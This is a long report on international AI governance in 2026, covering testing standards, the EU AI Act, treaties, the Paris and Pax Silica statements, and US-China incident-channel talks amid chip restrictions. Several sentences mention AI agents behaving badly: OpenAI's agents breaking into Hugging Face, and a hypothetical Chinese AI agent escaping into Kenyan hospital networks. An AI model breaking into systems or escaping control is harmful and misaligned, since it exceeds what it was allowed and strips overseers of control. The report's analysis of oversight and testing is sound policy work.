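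Members completed their first guidance document in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the subjects the guidance covers: how to define what a test is for, make results comparable, draw out a model's full ability and keep records. The guidance is voluntary for the outside testers it is meant for, and nobody checks whether the members themselves follow it.

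Such details can decide a result. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10 per cent, an institute that tries once has a 90 per cent chance of seeing it fail, while one that tries ten times has a 65 per cent chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Two governments could therefore use the same test on the same model and disagree in good faith about whether it can attack a company unaided.

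### Broader standards and treaties

Wider bodies have produced more formal documents, but few of them bind a developer.

| Arrangement | Who has obligations | What they have to do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Companies that want a certificate | Run a system for managing AI risks | Private auditors |
| EU AI Act | Companies that supply AI in the EU, wherever they are based | Meet legal requirements for certain systems and models | National authorities and the EU's AI Office |
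| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | A conference of member states, using their own reports |
| OECD reporting framework | Companies that volunteer | Publish answers about how they manage risks | Nobody verifies the answers |
| UN panel and dialogue | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody |

ISO and IEC are international organisations through which national standards bodies agree technical standards. Their standard 42001, published in December 2023, covers how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, assess the risks and review its own performance. A company can be certified for having these procedures without any of its models passing a safety test, so one certified developer could release a far more dangerous model than another.

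ISO's decision rule makes agreement easier than the WTO's does. A draft standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against, so a single objector cannot block it. The United States and China both take part in the committee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001. They can write such standards together because neither has to concede anything to the other.

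The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, relies on standards to turn general legal duties into instructions engineers can follow. The Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be accurate, secure and open to human oversight. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, largely because companies still had no standards to follow.

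The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation assess risks against its own objectives, whereas the EU AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. European committees therefore began a separate standard on quality management. A company with a 42001 certificate has done some of the work the Act requires but cannot rely on the certificate to show that it complies.

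The Act's rules for general-purpose models were not delayed. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful models have had to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to comply. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No other arrangement in the table gives an official that much power over a developer. The EU could grant this power because its members had already given it lawmaking powers, which the network and the UN do not have.

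The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, but signing does not make the main obligations binding. The treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council members, and it had not taken effect a year after it opened. It covers public authorities fully but lets each state choose how to address private companies, and it exempts national security. Those concessions helped attract signatures but left out much of what frontier developers do.

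The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, runs a voluntary reporting system based on a code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023. Since 2025, developers have been able to answer a common set of questions about how they identify risks, test models and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers, so readers can compare companies more easily than they could from each company's own documents. But a developer can make a weak process sound strong, because nobody inspects it.

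The UN has begun by seeking scientific agreement. The General Assembly created an expert panel in 2025, and Guterres announced at the AI summit in India in February 2026 that its 40 members had been appointed (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). According to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, the panel warned in June that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", and governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first UN dialogue on AI governance. Every country can attend the dialogue, including those with no testing institute, but the panel is advisory and neither body can order a test.

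### The split of 2026

In 2026 governments also began to sign statements with different priorities. On 25 June, thirty-five economies endorsed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published in full, at the Washington summit of Pax Silica, the US-led supply chain group. The signatories support "pro-innovation regulation", cross-border investment, more data centres and joint exports of AI technology. They want "secure and trusted" AI, but do not promise to test systems or report incidents.

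Jacob Helberg, who leads the group, said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The text is looser than his description, because "pro-innovation regulation" is vague enough that a government with strict rules can sign without repealing any of them.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, together with ten companies and four civil society groups. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026).

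ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that all signatories promised to build a common framework for testing advanced models, drawing on the network's work. The tests would cover cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and loss of human control. Signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public collection, and warn each other of serious incidents. Developers would also let qualified outsiders test their models and create ways to shut the models down. Governments would clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, and open confidential channels for whistleblowers.

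These promises are much more specific than those in the June statement, and it makes sense for companies to sign alongside governments when the companies hold the models. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency announced no timetable or penalties. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Britain and Japan joined the meeting but did not sign, although they have led much of the testing work that the signatories intend to build on. Only two of the network's ten members, Canada and France, signed.

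The two texts do not divide governments into opposing camps, since a government can want both investment and testing. Bahrain signed both, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*, and The National lists Finland, the Netherlands and Norway among the participants in Helberg's group. Governments disagree more sharply over global rules. At the February summit in India, American officials announced their "rejection of global governance", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The United States still signed the summit's non-binding declaration alongside China, Russia and the EU, MeriTalk reported.

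In September, British prime minister Andy Burnham proposed a "single set of global principles and standards", and Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Burnham plans to raise AI again when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the most ambitious proposal. At a conference in Barbados on 23 November, he called on states to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" with independent oversight within a year, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* reported that he suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.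 A framework of principles is possible in that time, but independent oversight is much less likely, because Washington and Beijing would have to admit inspectors and Guterres's successor takes office in January.

### How standards spread without a treaty

A safety standard can spread to other countries through trade. The EU AI Act applies to an American developer that offers its model in Europe, so the developer must either comply or give up the European market. Whether it also follows the European rules elsewhere depends on the cost of keeping two versions. Suppose that applying a European restriction worldwide would cost a company $6 million in lost sales. The company will apply it worldwide if a separate European version costs $10 million to build and maintain, but will restrict only its European customers if that version costs $2 million.

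AI companies often comply with a region's rules only in that region, since they can switch a feature off for users there. Testing and documentation spread more easily than limits on use, because a company that has tested a model for European regulators can show the same report to a customer in Brazil at almost no extra cost. Large customers can also press suppliers to get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, even where no law requires one.

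Under mutual recognition, governments accept each other's test results without needing identical laws. They have long done this for products such as electrical equipment, and the WTO's technical barriers agreement encourages it. Open Magazine's *Guterres Urges Science-Led Global Cooperation, Calls for Facts Over Hype* reports that Guterres made a similar case in India, saying that agreement on how to test systems and measure risk would "create interoperability".

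In October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed a 2024 partnership between their institutes and agreed to develop compatible security standards "to enable recognition", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). They will also explore coordinated tests and staff exchanges. Neither country has yet promised to accept the other's results.

Recognising other countries' test results can also weaken safety if governments share only passing results. A developer could try one institute after another until a dangerous model passed by luck, just as a front company can apply for export licences in several countries. To prevent this, institutes would have to report failures to each other, and developers would have to declare each test before it began.

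### Where recognition fails

Different legal duties are one obstacle to coordination. American testing agreements concentrate on national security, such as whether a model helps hackers. A European regulator also has to consider discrimination and other fundamental rights, so an American report covers only part of what it must assess. Developers have little to lose by cooperating fully with a voluntary test, but they may hold back if the same findings could lead to a fine in Europe.

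Secrecy is harder to resolve through negotiation. Even when a test question reveals nothing dangerous, an institute may keep it private so that developers cannot train models to answer it. In 2024 the British institute withheld its biology findings on both models and most of its hacking challenges. A government that recognises such a test has to trust a result it cannot reproduce.

Canada's institute has proposed a compromise, summarised by the AI Security Institute, in which testers would explain a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous material and techniques for defeating safeguards. Other governments could then judge the test's design but not the quality of its questions. Britain and Canada also plan to exchange sensitive reports through Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance they share with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. This would help the four of the network's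 ten members that belong to Five Eyes. The others, including Kenya and Singapore, would still have to take the most important results on trust.

Governments also disagree about which risks to test for. NIST noted in 2024 that what counts as a harmful request is often subjective and that approaches differ between the United States and Britain, whose institutes work unusually closely together. The differences are wider over loss of control, which the Paris signatories want to test for but the June statement does not mention. According to Libnanews, Japanese prime minister Sanae Takaichi supported more technical exchanges after the Paris meeting but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

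## Safety talks between the United States and China during chip restrictions

British and American testers could examine Kimi K3 without Chinese help because Moonshot AI had published the model's weights. They could not examine a model that a Chinese company kept private, and they would probably learn of an accident in a Chinese laboratory only if someone there told them. So China is one of the countries whose cooperation on safety matters most, even though it is the main country that chip controls exclude.

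### Trust and shared danger

One argument holds that exclusion destroys the trust that safety talks need. To discuss safety seriously, a government has to reveal things a rival could exploit, such as a failed test or a weak safeguard. It will hesitate to share them with a country trying to slow it down, and it may suspect that any limit proposed by its rival is another way for the rival to stay ahead. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* notes that Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it catching up. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told the newspaper that substance would come "only after mutual trust is built".

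China has also broken off safety talks in protest. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled meetings between the two militaries on avoiding accidents at sea.

The opposing argument is that rivals can cooperate on a specific danger without trusting each other more broadly. Neither government wants to mistake a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack, regardless of which has the better chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took this view in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to keep competing but wanted talks to prevent a misunderstanding "between our two systems".

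Restrictions may give the country they target a reason to talk. In *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), CSIS judged in May that Beijing was trying to forestall new American export controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said much the same in November, according to NDTV. But a government that negotiates for this reason mostly wants chips, and Washington left chip controls out of its proposal for incident alerts, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Restrictions could therefore bring Xi Jinping to a summit without making Chinese officials more willing to discuss a failed safety test.

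### Beijing in May, Washington in September

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced that the two leaders wanted "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". They discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formally create one. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited the visit with making the treatment of AI more pragmatic. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists published by Stanford's DigiChina project, called the promise of the new channels for consultation uncertain.

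On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation (training one model on another's output). China called the accusation groundless. Twelve days later Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, announced a US-China AI dialogue and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

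Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) describes the two leaders' different approaches to AI when Xi visited Washington that week. Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control. Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) reported that, according to China's account of the talks, Xi also proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI. That proposal is hard to reconcile with Trump's statement that China agreed with him.

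The two governments' written statements match much more closely. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a further exchange in November and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), contains the same commitments in almost the same words. These commitments appear to reflect a real agreement, although neither text describes how the channel would work.

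They did not quite agree on what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

### A channel that does not yet work

The incident channel was still not operational in mid-November, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. The two governments relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. There appears to be no public report that the channel had opened by early December.

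Its value will depend on details that the governments have not published, such as what counts as an incident and how soon they must report one. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much priority each government gave it.

It will also depend on whether the recipient believes the message. Suppose Washington detects an AI-run attack on an electricity grid, traces it to Chinese servers and sees a 30 per cent chance that Beijing ordered it. Beijing then sends a message calling it an accident. If Beijing would send that message after 90 per cent of real accidents and 60 per cent of ordered attacks, the chance that it ordered this one falls only to:

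(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 22%

If the message came with computer logs so hard to fake that Beijing could produce them after only 10 per cent of ordered attacks, the chance that the attack was ordered would fall to about 5 per cent. Evidence can therefore partly replace trust. But Washington might also learn from the logs how a Chinese system operates, and Beijing may refuse to send them if it feels threatened.

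Another difficulty is that companies are likely to know about an accident before their governments do. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, the White House could not have warned Beijing until OpenAI or Hugging Face told it what was happening. The Straits Times lists the lack of private-sector involvement among the doubts about the proposed system.

### The chip rule and China's answer

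On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department released its rule on remote access and on chip exports to five countries. The rule, which took effect on the day of the meeting, threatened a large part of China's plans for computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

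The Commerce Department developed the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Bessent was therefore preparing the safety dialogue while his department, the Treasury, helped direct the restriction. He evidently thought the two were compatible, but Chinese officials could as easily have concluded that he was cutting off their chips while offering to build trust.

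China's commerce ministry answered on 17 November with "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition". It threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted but also asked for talks, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* reports that the foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction". Both ministries said it broke understandings with Washington. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held back new technology restrictions and China allowed critical mineral exports. American officials complained that Chinese magnets were arriving more slowly than promised.

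China took a much milder step on 24 November, extending the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). China had imposed the ban in December 2024 in retaliation for earlier chip controls, so reviving it would have been an obvious response. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund noted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the extension lasts only two months and leaves China's general licensing rules in place. Beijing can still retaliate in January, when the wider trade truce also expires.

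Military talks also continued. The working group on maritime safety, whose meetings China had cancelled in 2022, met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The two militaries were also making slow progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

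All this is evidence against the claim that a new chip restriction ends cooperation, but it is weaker evidence that restrictions do no harm. China had strong reasons to protect the trade truce regardless of its views on AI safety, and a government can keep attending meetings while saying less in them.

### What Shenzhen produced

Trump and Xi talked for about an hour on 19 November, and both were upbeat about relations, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). China's account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. The same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that the two leaders still disagreed on rules for AI.

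On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. In Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain "under human control" but did not mention military decisions. The two accounts are compatible, but Xi's general call for human control does not commit China to it in military operations.

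| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| The name "super intelligence" | The leaders agreed to use it | China respects the American wording |
| New limits on AI | Trump: China does not want them either | Xi: the two countries should prevent misuse |
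| Humans in military decisions | Bessent: the leaders agreed | Xi: AI should remain under human control |

In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. The new understanding would cover far more decisions, but it is based on a television interview.

Bessent's wording also varied. The Straits Times quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to launching a "major military operation". Under the second version, a person could approve an operation and leave AI to choose every target. An officer who approves a thousand targets in an afternoon is involved in each decision, but only minimally. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

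### The Cold War comparison

The United States and the Soviet Union also held safety talks while CoCom was restricting exports to the Soviet bloc. Their warships and aircraft followed each other closely, and some collided. The two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It told commanders to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and not aim weapons at the other side's ships in mock attacks. Naval attachés passed on reports of incidents, and officers from both navies met every year to review them. The next day, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the first agreements limiting their countries' nuclear missiles and missile defences.

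CoCom's embargo continued for another 22 years. The case shows that a government can deny a rival technology and still agree with it on how to avoid accidents. The naval agreement needed little trust because it did not limit the size of either fleet or require either side to reveal ship designs. The agreement also didn't stop the Soviet Union from evading the embargo by secretly buying the Toshiba and Kongsberg equipment for quieter submarines.

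The comparison with naval and nuclear agreements is a useful guide to a narrow channel for discussing incidents, but a poor one for anything more ambitious. Navies command their own ships, whereas most advanced AI systems belong to companies. A captain can usually see which ship has hit his, but investigators may need weeks to trace an attack run by AI. The nuclear agreements could be checked because satellites could count missile silos, but satellites cannot show whether a person or a machine chose a target.

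The embargo also had less to do with the subject of the talks in 1972. Captains could agree to keep their distance without discussing who was allowed to buy computers. AI safety talks can't avoid chips for long, because one of the main proposals for slowing dangerous development is to limit computing power, and China would see such a limit as another form of the existing restriction. CoCom's embargo was more than twenty years old by 1972, so it surprised no one at the summit.

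China has much more economic leverage than the Soviet Union had. For example, it produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium. This leverage makes it easier for China to retaliate, but it also gives the United States a stronger reason to keep talking.

### Countries outside the channel

The naval agreement eventually spread to other countries. Britain signed its own version with Moscow in 1986, and other NATO members followed. In 2014 about twenty navies, including those of the United States and China, adopted a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea. An AI channel could spread in the same way, first through similar bilateral agreements and then through a common text. But Britain's version came 14 years after the original agreement and the common code came 42 years after it, which is far too slow for AI.

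It would be quicker for Washington and Beijing to briefly tell any country at risk what had happened and which systems to disconnect, while keeping the sensitive details between themselves. The published terms of the channel would not require either government to warn Kenya if a Chinese AI agent escaped into Kenyan hospital networks. The two governments would also decide between themselves what counted as a serious incident. Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and any method they agreed on would put pressure on institutes that had no part in choosing it. Other countries would still benefit if the channel stopped an accident from becoming a war.

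More ambitious agreements would need ways to check what AI chips are doing. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a design in which each AI chip would have two extra processors to verify its behaviour. Two rival blocs would each make one to the same specification, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. A third country might then be able to rely on these checks without trusting either bloc, as long as it trusted that the two weren't colluding.

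Someone would still have to check that the factories were honest. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining perhaps one finished device in 1,000. If a cheat had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 100 devices it would be only about 10 per cent. Sampling therefore works better against a secret data centre than against model theft, which might take only one compromised device. The design also needs a casing that both blocs trust and, eventually, an international body to oversee production. Building it would take far more cooperation than setting up a hotline.

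The next chance to widen the talks is the G20 summit near Miami, which begins on 14 December and where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that Washington had cut back the group's agenda and regarded the summit largely as a setting for the two leaders' meeting. Trump also expects 14 or 15 leaders from outside the G20 to attend, mostly without speaking, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*.
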